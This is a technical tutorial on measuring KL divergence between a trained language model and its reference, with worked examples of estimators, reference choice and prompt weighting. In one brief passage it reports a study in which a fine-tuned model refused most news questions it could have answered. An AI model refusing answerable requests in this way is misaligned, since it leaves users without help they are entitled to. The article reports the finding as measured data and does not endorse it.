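# Prompt-averaged KL divergence: measuring how far a language model has moved from its reference model

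## The divergence for one prompt and its average over prompts

Given any text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce an answer, a computer draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The user's text is the prompt, written x, and the finished continuation is the response, written y. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over all possible responses to each prompt. Researchers call a rule that gives such a distribution for each prompt a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A model combined with a selection procedure is also a policy. For example, best-of-n draws n responses from the model and returns the one with the highest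 score.

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further, often to produce responses that earn a higher reward. The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores response y to prompt x. It may come from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements. Training for reward changes the language model's distribution over responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how far that distribution has moved from the reference policy π_ref, normally the model before the further training.

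The prompt-averaged KL divergence measures how far a model has drifted from its reference model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2024) tracks it as a proxy for lost abilities and over-optimisation of the reward. During training, developers subtract a multiple of it from the reward to limit the drift. Researchers also compare training methods by plotting the reward against this divergence.

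### One prompt, then many

Fix a prompt x and draw a response y from the policy under study, π. The log-ratio of that response is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which is positive when π gives the response more probability than π_ref does and negative when π gives it less. The per-prompt divergence is the mean log-ratio over responses drawn from π:

D(x) = KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = E_{y∼π(·|x)} [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

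With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A log-ratio of one nat means π makes the response about 2.72 times as likely as π_ref does. Individual log-ratios can be positive or negative, but their mean is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies give identical distributions for that prompt. The sum runs over infinitely many possible responses, so researchers estimate D(x) from a sample of responses.

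A different prompt brings different distributions and so a different divergence. To get one figure for a model, one has to choose a distribution of prompts, μ, and average:

D^μ = E_{x∼μ} D(x)

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define the two quantities separately in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They prove a bound for each single prompt, then extend it to the average as a corollary. Other papers use looser notation. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) omit the prompt from their formulas in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, after noting that researchers report the average over a corpus of prompts for prompted models. Mudgal and colleagues write plain KL(π‖π_ref) for the average. Readers who see that symbol have to work out which of the two quantities it means.

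The average divergence D^μ depends on the prompt distribution μ as well as on the two models. If a model has moved by 0.368 nats on one prompt and not at all on another, weighting the prompts equally gives an average of 0.184 nats. Giving the first prompt 90% of the weight raises the average to 0.331 nats, even though neither model has changed.

### Reverse and forward

The value of 0.368 comes from about the smallest example possible. Suppose a prompt admits only two responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. Weighting each by how often π produces the response gives

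0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.368 nats.

The divergence of 0.368 nats is the average evidence for π that each response from π gives an observer who does not know which of the two policies is answering. If the observer starts from even odds, about eight responses bring the expected log-odds to the equivalent of 20 to 1.

Now exchange the two policies, so that the average runs over the reference policy's responses:

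0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats.

KL is therefore not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. KL(π‖π_ref), the quantity in D(x), is usually called the reverse KL, and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the names this way, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π), so the order of the arguments identifies the quantity more reliably than the name does.

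The reverse KL grows when π often produces responses that are improbable under π_ref, and it is infinite when π can produce a response to which π_ref gives probability zero. The forward KL grows when π has become unlikely to produce what π_ref produces, and it is infinite when π gives probability zero to any such response. Pushing the two-response policy further towards its favourite makes the contrast plain. The reference stays at 0.5 and 0.5 throughout:

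| Probabilities under π | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.685 | 2.761 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | infinite |

The reverse KL levels off at ln 2, while the forward KL has no upper bound. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a general lower bound. If the distribution to be covered gives a group of responses probability a, and the model gives the group probability b, the forward KL is at least a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which goes to infinity as b shrinks to zero. Ordinary training on text minimises a forward KL, from the data to the model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the tendency of such models to spread probability widely, including over text nobody has written, to this infinite penalty.

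Losing responses increases reverse KL much less than forward KL. If a policy keeps only responses that made up a share s of the reference policy's probability, and their relative proportions don't change, its reverse KL is log(1/s). Dropping 99 out of 100 equally likely ways to solve a problem therefore gives a reverse KL of 4.6 nats. A reverse KL of 0.1 nats is compatible with the complete loss of responses that made up about 9.5% of the reference policy's output.

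A raw language model gives every token some positive probability, so exact zeros are rare. Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens introduce them. The forward KL becomes infinite if such a rule cuts tokens from π alone, and the reverse KL can become infinite if it cuts them from π_ref.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions of the KL divergence for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics. They trained it by reinforcement learning until just before its score on held-out competition problems began to fall. They then continued training from that checkpoint, which also served as the reference policy, with reverse-KL penalties of different strengths. After 100 more steps, stronger penalties had reduced the reverse KL drastically and the forward KL much less. Penalty weights of up to 0.1 only delayed the fall in the score, while a weight of 1.0 prevented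 it but also stopped any progress. Huang and colleagues attributed the fall to the model no longer using some solution paths. The high forward KL is consistent with that explanation, but a divergence alone is not enough to identify which paths were lost or whether the score depended on them.

### Token by token

A response usually has many tokens, and the divergence accumulates along them. Write h_t for the context at position t: the prompt together with the tokens of the response before that position. The probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

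log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [log π(y_t|h_t) − log π_ref(y_t|h_t)]

The end marker counts as a token here. To average this over responses from π, hold the context at position t fixed and average over the next token alone. The result is the KL between the two next-token distributions in that context. Averaging over the contexts that π itself generates, and adding up the positions, gives the chain rule:

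D(x) = E_{y∼π(·|x)} Σ_t KL(π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t))

Tang and Munos state it in this form, and *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives the algebra line by line for texts of a fixed length.

It is easy to overlook that the contexts have to come from π. Suppose the first token is "yes" or "no", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under π and 0.5 each under π_ref. After "yes" the two models agree on everything that follows; after "no" their continuations diverge by 2 nats. The divergence of the whole response is

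0.368 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.568 nats.

Averaging the same next-token divergences along responses from the reference policy would give 0.368 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.368, which is neither the reverse nor the forward KL of the response. The example also shows that an early token contributes its own term and affects later terms by changing which contexts arise. Yao and colleagues show that a common way of training with a KL penalty, which treats each token's term as a separate loss, omits this effect on later terms.

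Next-token divergences are never negative, so each further token can only add to the total, which is why long responses give large values. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the simple case in which the tokens of a response are independent of one another. If each of m tokens has a divergence of δ, the response has a divergence of exactly mδ. Tokens from real models are not independent, but the chain rule lets us use the same formula with δ as an average. An average of 0.01 nats per token gives 2 nats over 200 tokens and 50 nats over 5,000. A model that writes out long reasoning can therefore have a large D(x) even though its next-token distributions hardly differ from those of the reference policy. Converting between per-token and per-response figures requires the response lengths.

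### Prompts and responses together

D^μ is an average of divergences, and it is also a single KL divergence in its own right. Imagine a log of conversations, where each entry is a prompt drawn from μ and a response drawn from π. A pair (x, y) appears in the log with probability μ(x)π(y|x). With the reference policy answering, the probability would be μ(x)π_ref(y|x). In the log-ratio of the two, μ(x) cancels. What remains is the log-ratio of the response given its prompt, and its mean over the log is D^μ:

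KL(μ(x)π(y|x) ‖ μ(x)π_ref(y|x)) = D^μ

Information theorists call this quantity the conditional divergence, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* lists the identity among its basic properties. The ordinary rules for KL therefore hold for D^μ. It is zero only if the two policies agree on every prompt with positive probability under μ, and it is infinite if D(x) is infinite for even one such prompt.

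Things change if somebody throws the prompts away and keeps only the responses. The pooled distribution of responses is p(y) = Σ_x μ(x)π(y|x) for the policy, and p_ref(y), computed in the same way, for the reference. The same chain rule, with the response taken before the prompt, splits D^μ in two:

D^μ = KL(p ‖ p_ref) + E_{y∼p} KL(π(x|y) ‖ π_ref(x|y))

Here π(x|y) is the probability that x was the prompt, given that the response was y. The last term cannot be negative, so D^μ is at least as large as the divergence between the pooled responses.

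The gap can be the whole of it. Take two equally likely prompts, "Is 7 prime?" and "Is 8 prime?". The reference policy answers "yes" to the question about 7 with probability 0.9 and "no" to the question about 8 with probability 0.9. After some unfortunate training, the policy has these probabilities swapped. Pooled over the two prompts, "yes" makes up half of the answers before and after, so the pooled divergence is zero. On each prompt, however, the divergence is

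0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats,

and D^μ is 1.76 nats as well. Anyone who watched only the stream of answers would notice nothing, although the model is now wrong nine times out of ten. For the same reason, a comparison of word counts or overall refusal rates between two piles of output can miss a change that shows up clearly once each response stands next to its prompt.

### Reward minus a price on divergence

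In training, the divergence acts as a price on drift. For one prompt, the KL-regularised objective is to choose π(·|x) so as to maximise

E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x, y) − β D(x),

where β > 0 is the price of one nat in units of reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all of its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

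π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The constant Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. A response that π_ref never produces still has probability zero, whatever its reward. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

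The proof takes two lines. Since log π* equals log π_ref + r/β − log Z, the divergence of any policy π from π* is

KL(π ‖ π*) = D(x) − E[r]/β + log Z(x).

Multiplying by β and rearranging turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π*. The same argument appears in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* and, for β = 1, in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024).

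The two-response example fits the formula. If the favoured response earns a reward of 1, the other earns 0, and β is 0.455, the exponential factor for the favoured response is exp(1/0.455), or about 9. This changes the reference policy's even odds to 9 to 1, which gives the policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its objective is 0.9 − 0.455 × 0.368 = 0.73, compared with 0.50 for staying at the reference policy and 1 − 0.455 × 0.693 = 0.68 for always giving the favoured response.

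A small β makes the optimum itself very concentrated. At β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^10, about 22,000. Responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under π_ref, so a rare correct answer remains rare beside a common one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* therefore warns against explaining a loss of variety by the direction of the KL alone. The reward, the reference policy, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target distribution, and in common settings both directions tend to produce a concentrated target. This calls for some caution about the explanation in *ARMOR*, which relies heavily on the direction.

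Yang and colleagues solve the closely related problem of maximizing expected reward while keeping D(x) at or below a cap Δ. The solution belongs to the same family as π*, with β chosen so that D(x) equals Δ. They also prove that any policy that satisfies the cap and has an expected reward within ε of the optimal policy's is within ε/β nats of that optimal policy.

These solutions all treat one prompt at a time, but as Beirami and colleagues point out, in practice one can only solve the problem with a further average over prompts. The objective is then the expected reward over μ minus β D^μ. If π could be any rule, averaging would not change the solution for the prompts in μ, because the average is highest when each prompt's own term is highest. But a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so raising the term for one prompt may lower it for another, and prompts outside μ do not count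 toward the objective.

Even for the ideal solution π*, the divergence varies across prompts. On a prompt where all responses earn the same reward, π* equals π_ref and D(x) is zero, while on the two-response prompt the same β gives 0.368 nats. A cap on D^μ is therefore looser than the same cap on every D(x). For example, an average of 1 nat allows one prompt in a hundred to have a divergence of 100 nats if the rest have none.

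## Choosing the reference model and the prompts

Measuring D^μ requires first choosing a reference policy and a prompt distribution, and these choices determine what the value measures.

### Which model to measure from

Most chat models are trained in stages, and the model from any stage can serve as the reference. Developers first train a base model to continue text. They then train it on example conversations and human preferences to produce an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests and refuses some of them. Many developers train that model further for mathematics, code or a company's own subject.

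The divergence from the base model covers all training after pretraining. Most people who fine-tune a finished chat model want to measure only the later specialisation, which they can do by using the instruction-tuned model as the reference. If the reference is a previous checkpoint of the same run, the divergence covers only the training since that checkpoint.

Whether a small divergence is good depends on the reference model. *SafeCOMM* (2025) gave harmful prompts to chat models fine-tuned on telecommunications data and measured their KL at each token from the base models, which had no safety training. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and then fell quickly. The paper interpreted this as a bad sign because it took the fall to mean that the safety training survived only in the opening words, so a model might begin with a refusal and then comply. The paper also repaired one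 model and measured its divergence from the safety-trained chat model, where a small divergence meant that the repair had worked.

Divergences measured from successive references do not sum to the total divergence from the original model. Take the two-response prompt again, and suppose that the favoured response has a probability of 0.5 under the original model, 0.9 after one stage of training and 0.99 after another. The two stages have divergences of 0.368 and 0.071 nats, 0.439 in total, but the final model's divergence from the original is 0.637 nats. A team that moves its reference forward to the latest checkpoint, as Huang and colleagues did in *ARMOR*, can't calculate the total drift by adding the divergences of the stages.

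The reason is an identity that holds for any intermediate model. Write π_parent for the model from which the training under study started:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_parent) + E_{y∼π} [log π_parent(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

In the example, KL(π ‖ π_parent) is 0.071 nats and the last term is 0.566 nats, which add up to 0.637 nats. Only KL(π ‖ π_parent) measures the effect of the latest training. The last term compares two older models on the new model's responses, and it can be positive or negative. It is zero if the reference is the parent. If the reference is an earlier ancestor, the total measures the drift over several stages of training. If the reference belongs to another branch of the family, the total mixes the effects of training that only the tested model received with those of training that only the reference received, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

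The same problem arises with simpler measures of behaviour. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the open OLMo 3 models, whose Instruct and Think versions both descend from one base model. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the final Think model 7.6% and the final Instruct model 3.9%. Think was therefore much safer than the base model but less safe than Instruct. Latif and colleagues don't name reasoning as the cause of the gap between Think and Instruct, because the two branches also differ in their data and training objectives. Another model trained from the same base is a sensible reference for deciding which of the two to deploy, but a poor one for finding out what a training method does.

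### Which prompts to average over

The choice of μ decides which behaviour counts. Five sources are common:

| Source of the prompts | Question the average answers |
|---|---|
| Training prompts | How far did the model move where the training rewarded it? |
| Held-out prompts from the same source | Does it move as far on new tasks of the same kind? |
| Prompts from earlier tasks | Did the new training change its answers to old tasks? |
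| Deployment traffic | How different will users find it? |
| Safety-critical prompts | Did it change where a mistake would do most harm? |

Averaging over training prompts takes the least extra computation, because a training program that applies a KL penalty already computes this average, but it covers the narrowest range of prompts. Held-out prompts show whether the drift is specific to the training prompts, and studies of forgetting use prompts from earlier tasks. Deployment traffic comes closest to what users will experience, but it shifts over time and may contain few of the requests that worry safety researchers, so they build special prompt sets.

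The choice of safety prompts depends on where developers want the model to change. During safety training, they want it to answer harmful prompts differently and ordinary prompts as before. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) therefore applies a KL penalty only on benign prompts, with the model before safety training as the reference. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses the reverse situation, in which a customer fine-tunes a model that is already safe, and its penalty keeps the model close to the original on the safety data. Averaging over a mixture of benign and harmful prompts would combine changes that developers wanted with changes they didn't. It also wouldn't distinguish a new refusal from a lost one, since both increase the KL.

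### Moving from one prompt distribution to another

Suppose a developer has measured D^μ on a test set, but users send prompts from a different distribution ν. The per-prompt divergences D(x) stay the same, and only their weights change:

D^ν = Σ_x ν(x) D(x) = Σ_x μ(x) · [ν(x)/μ(x)] · D(x) = E_{x∼μ} [(ν(x)/μ(x)) D(x)]

Multiplying and dividing by μ(x) is allowed only if μ gives positive probability to every prompt that ν can draw. Since D(x) is never negative, replacing each ratio by the largest one, M, can only increase the sum:

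D^ν ≤ M · D^μ, where M = max_x ν(x)/μ(x)

Real prompts are too varied for ν(x)/μ(x) to be known for each one, so in practice one works with categories. Suppose safety prompts make up 1% of the test set and 10% of use, and the test prompts in each category resemble those of users. The ratio is then 0.10/0.01 = 10 for safety prompts and 0.90/0.99 = 0.909 for all others. If the test gives D^μ = 0.5 nats, the largest ratio implies that the divergence in use is at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 nats, and the smallest implies that it is at least 0.909 × 0.5 = 0.45 nats.

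Both extremes are possible. All of the divergence may sit on the safety prompts, at 50 nats each, or none of it. The developer can do much better by reporting the two categories separately. If the average is 20.3 nats on safety prompts and 0.3 on the rest, then

D^μ = 0.01 × 20.3 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.5 nats

D^ν = 0.10 × 20.3 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 2.3 nats.

No bound is needed here, and a reader with other users in mind can put in other weights.

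There is also a bound that doesn't hang on the single largest ratio. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study a reward model that learned from one set of prompts and has to score responses to another. They measure the mismatch between the prompts by the root mean square of the ratio, C = √(E_μ[(ν/μ)²]). Their argument uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which works just as well with D(x) in place of the reward model's error:

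D^ν ≤ C · √(E_μ[D(x)²])

For the 1% and 10% example, C is 1.35. If every prompt has its category's average divergence, the root mean square of D(x) is 2.05 nats, so the bound is 2.8 nats. The largest ratio gives a bound of 5 nats, and the true value is 2.3 nats. Computing the tighter bound requires the spread of D(x) over prompts as well as its mean.

Neither bound covers prompts that μ never draws, where the ratio is infinite. A policy could match its reference exactly on every prompt in a test set and answer every other prompt with gibberish, and D^μ would still be zero. Trained networks don't usually do this, because they use the same weights for all prompts, but the mathematics doesn't rule it out. An average over mathematics problems therefore puts no limit on how far the model has moved on requests for private data.

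### The same models on different prompts

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measured how much the KL varies across kinds of prompts. They had found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often did worse than instruction-tuned models on toxicity, stereotyping, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. They suspected a broad shift in the models' distributions over responses, so they measured the KL for 1.5-billion-parameter models from the open Qwen2.5 family and its relatives.

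Kini and colleagues drew responses from the tested model and averaged the responses' log-ratios over the prompts in each evaluation. They used three families of prompts. The "out-of-distribution" prompts are news questions that the model must answer with only the exact answer. In the ethics prompts, the model must judge whether an action was "wrong" or "not wrong". In the toxicity prompts, it must continue an offensive sentence for about 150 words. For the ethics and toxicity prompts, the researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the user's text.

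They tested three reasoning models, each labelled by the last method of training:

- DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview stands for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to a prompt against one another.
- s1.1-1.5B stands for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written examples of reasoning.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B stands for distillation, which means training on the output of a stronger model.

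The reference for all three is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For comparison, Kini and colleagues also measured that model from its own base, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The results, in nats per response, are these:

| Prompts and system prompt | Instruct, from base | GRPO | SFT | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 13.35 | 8.47 | 294.32 | 12.27 |
| Ethics, benign | 8.59 | 19.28 | 409.57 | 26.59 |
| Ethics, jailbreak | 9.50 | 22.57 | 430.43 | 31.81 |
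| Toxicity, benign | 23.38 | 345.65 | 474.24 | 357.40 |
| Toxicity, adversarial | 18.93 | 345.14 | 473.65 | 352.31 |
| Toxicity, non-toxic | 16.86 | 324.93 | 465.22 | 330.12 |

Within a column, only the prompts change. The GRPO model's divergence is 8.47 nats on news questions and 345.65 nats, 41 times as much, on toxicity prompts with a benign system prompt. Which model has moved further from its reference also depends on the prompts. The GRPO model is closer to its reference than the instruction-tuned model is to its base on news questions, but about 15 to 19 times as far away on the toxicity prompts. Changing the system prompt from encouraging toxic language to forbidding it has a much smaller effect, lowering the GRPO model's divergence by about 6%.

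Length probably explains some of the jump from news questions to toxicity, because the toxicity prompts ask for much longer answers and reasoning traces can lengthen any response. Kini and colleagues give no response lengths, so we can't convert their totals into nats per token. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports on 48 ways of fine-tuning a model. Most moved the model 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token from its starting point, and helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3. At 0.3 nats per token, a response of about 1,150 tokens reaches 346 nats. The toxicity figures may therefore reflect a moderate change spread over long responses or a drastic change in short ones.

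Kini and colleagues observe that the models with the largest divergences tend to show the sharpest losses of trustworthiness. The SFT model fits this pattern on the toxicity prompts, where its average toxicity score under benign system prompts is 40.35%, against 11.93% for the reference. The pattern is weaker on news questions. The GRPO model has the smallest divergence, yet it refused only 14% of questions about events after its training data ended, while the reference refused 29%. Kini and colleagues count that as a loss, because the training data can't contain the answers. The SFT model, with a divergence of 294 nats, refused 57% of these questions, which counts as a gain, but it also refused most of the 2023 questions that it should have tried to answer. Kini and colleagues call their KL analysis diagnostic, not causal, and note that it covers only a subset of their models and prompt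 families.

### Checking the family tree

Kini and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the matched baseline for all three reasoning models. It is the parent of only one of them. According to the model card of simplescaling's *s1.1-1.5B*, the developers did fine-tune that model from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The card of Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview* gives a different parent: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the very model in the distillation column. DeepSeek in turn made the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as the company reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the same starting points for both. Qwen2.5-Math is a Qwen2.5 base model that had further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics, while the Instruct model went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a separate branch, according to *A Comparative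 Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). The family has two lines:

- Qwen2.5-1.5B → Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct → s1.1-1.5B
- Qwen2.5-1.5B → Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview

The SFT column therefore measures the effect of one round of fine-tuning on its starting model, as does the column for the Instruct model. (The s1.1 card lists the model as not evaluated and recommends a much larger version, so it may make SFT look worse than it usually is.) The GRPO and distillation columns measure the distance between two branches, which includes the effects of the mathematics pretraining, the distillation, and the instruction tuning that only the reference had.

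In all six rows, DeepScaleR is slightly closer to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct than its parent, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is. The GRPO column puts DeepScaleR 346 nats from the reference on the benign toxicity prompts, but the distance was 12 nats greater before reinforcement learning began. Most of the gap probably existed before that training, so attributing all 346 nats to reinforcement learning would be a mistake. How far reinforcement learning moved the model can't be determined from these figures, because two models can be equally far from a third and still differ a good deal from each other. That would require measuring DeepScaleR's divergence from its parent on the same prompts.

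The mismatch also undermines an argument about behaviour. Kini and colleagues attribute the higher toxicity of the GRPO models to GRPO itself, because DeepCoder, which was trained on programming tasks, shows the same rise as DeepScaleR, which was trained on mathematics. But the model card for Agentica's *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview* lists the same distilled parent as DeepScaleR's. Under benign system prompts, the average toxicity score is 23.29% for that parent, 23.59% for DeepScaleR and 23.85% for DeepCoder. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for roughly half a point at most of the rise of about twelve percentage points over Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The rest was already present in the parent, which never went through Qwen's instruction tuning.

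### Details a report needs

Researchers who publish a divergence should give the exact name of the reference checkpoint and state whether the tested model descends from it. They should also give the source of the prompts and, if the set mixes several kinds, report the average for each kind so that readers can reweight the averages.

A report of the divergence should include the system prompt because it is part of x. Latif and colleagues trained a model with a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests, then removed that prompt for testing, since users of open models may not supply one. A divergence logged during such training would describe the model under an instruction that its users may not give.

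For the same reason, the report should name the chat template, which is the set of markers that software puts around the system prompt and the user's text. Two people can run identical weights with different templates. For example, seokhyun's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, a copy of Agentica's model on the sharing site Hugging Face, keeps the original weights but uses the distilled parent's template. Settings of this kind can matter a good deal. When Latif and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without changing its weights, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. If the tested model and the reference normally use different templates, the report should also say whether both received the same text or each received its own format. Kini and colleagues print their system prompts but not the template they used for the KL, so anyone repeating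 the measurement across the Qwen and DeepSeek models has to guess the template.

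## Estimating the divergence on one prompt

D(x) for a single prompt has to be estimated from a sample of responses because there are too many possible responses to sum over exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens. Amini and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is hard even for two arbitrary finite-state models, which are much simpler than neural networks.

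### Sampling and scoring

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Put the prompt into the chat template and draw M responses from π, keeping the end marker of each.
2. Run both models over the prompt and each response, and record the log-probability that each model gives to every token of the response.
3. Add up the log-probabilities and subtract the reference policy's total from π's. The result is the log-ratio of the response, written ℓ below.
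4. Average the M log-ratios.

Only π generates text. The reference model scores each response in a single pass, since all the tokens are already known. Step 2 requires the probability that π gives to a response. A language model provides this probability directly, but a best-of-n procedure does not, so best-of-n needs other methods.

The average can be far from D(x) when M is small. For the policy that gives its two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with a reference of 0.5 each, the true divergence is 0.368 nats. If ten draws contain the rarer response once, the estimate equals the true divergence. If they contain it twice, the estimate is 0.148, and if they don't contain it, the estimate is 0.588. The typical error is the standard deviation of one log-ratio divided by √M, which here is 0.66/√10, or about 0.21 nats.

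### Three formulas for a single response

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three quantities that one can average in step 4. He called them k1, k2 and k3. Write r for the ratio π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), which equals e^(−ℓ). Then

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = ℓ + (r − 1)

The plain log-ratio, k1, is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions is the true value. This follows from the definition of D(x) as the mean log-ratio. But k1 is noisy, and many responses have a negative log-ratio even though the divergence is never negative.

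Each value of k2 is at least zero, but k2 is biased. The mean of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean, so

E[k2] = ½ (Var[ℓ] + D(x)²).

This equals D(x) only if the variance of the log-ratio is 2D(x) − D(x)². When the two policies are close, the variance is about 2D(x) and D(x)² is negligible, so the bias of k2 is small. Schulman reached the same conclusion by showing that the mean of k2 and the KL have the same second-order approximation. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the approximation that the variance is twice the KL to estimate divergences between models.

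To get k3, Schulman added a term to k1 that has a mean of zero but tends to move in the opposite direction. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Its mean is zero because

E[r] = Σ_y π(y|x) · π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) = 1,

provided that π can produce every response that π_ref can. So k3 is unbiased too, and it is never negative, because e^(−ℓ) is always at least 1 − ℓ.

For the policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the three means are 0.368, 0.285 and 0.368 nats. The next table adds a policy closer to the reference and one further away. The reference stays at 0.5 and 0.5, and all values are in nats:

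| Probabilities under π | D(x), and mean of k1 and k3 | Mean of k2 | SD of k1 | SD of k2 | SD of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.0201 | 0.0199 | 0.199 | 0.0041 | 0.0055 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.659 | 0.337 | 0.674 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.307 | 0.457 | 0.738 | 4.467 |

Near the reference, k3 is far better than k1. In the first row, k1 needs almost 10,000 responses to bring the standard error down to 10% of the true value, and k3 needs eight. But at 0.9 and 0.1, k3 is slightly noisier than k1, and at 0.99 and 0.01 its standard deviation is almost ten times that of k1.

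Schulman's tests, which compared pairs of normal distributions with equal variance, did not show this reversal. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, while that of k3 was 1.42 times. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the true value, and k2 had a bias of 25%. He concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than k2. However, neither of his examples had a response that was common under the reference and very rare under π.

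Such responses make r very large. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance of ℓ and r is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL, which gives

Var[k3] = Var[k1] + Var[r] − 2 [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)].

So k3 reduces the variance only if Var[r] is less than twice the sum of the two divergences. In the second row of the table, Var[r] is 1.778 and twice the sum is 1.758, so k3 slightly increases the variance. Multiplying r − 1 by a coefficient smaller than 1 would help. The best coefficient here is 0.494, which removes the variance completely because, with only two responses, ℓ is a linear function of r. With real models, researchers have to estimate the coefficient from a pilot sample.

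Most training programs apply k3 to each token and add up the results. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) proves that this sum is also an unbiased estimate of D(x). For a given context, the ratio of the two next-token probabilities has a mean of 1, so every correction term averages to zero. The token-level form is much less prone to extreme values. If the ratio is 1.02 at each of 200 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is 1.02^200, or about 52. The correction is about 51 nats for the whole-response form of k3 and 4 nats for the token-level form.

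### Using the whole next-token distribution

All three formulas use only the probabilities of the tokens that π happened to draw. But at each position, both models also produce probabilities for every other token in the vocabulary. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator of Amini and colleagues uses all of them:

D̂_RB = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_t KL(π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t))

The contexts h_t come from the M sampled responses, and the sum includes the position where π draws the end marker. For each context, the program computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. The method is named after the Rao–Blackwell theorem, which concerns replacing a random quantity by its conditional mean. The estimator is unbiased by the token chain rule, and it is never negative because every next-token divergence is at least zero. In the two-response example, where the response is a single token, it gives 0.368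 nats every time.

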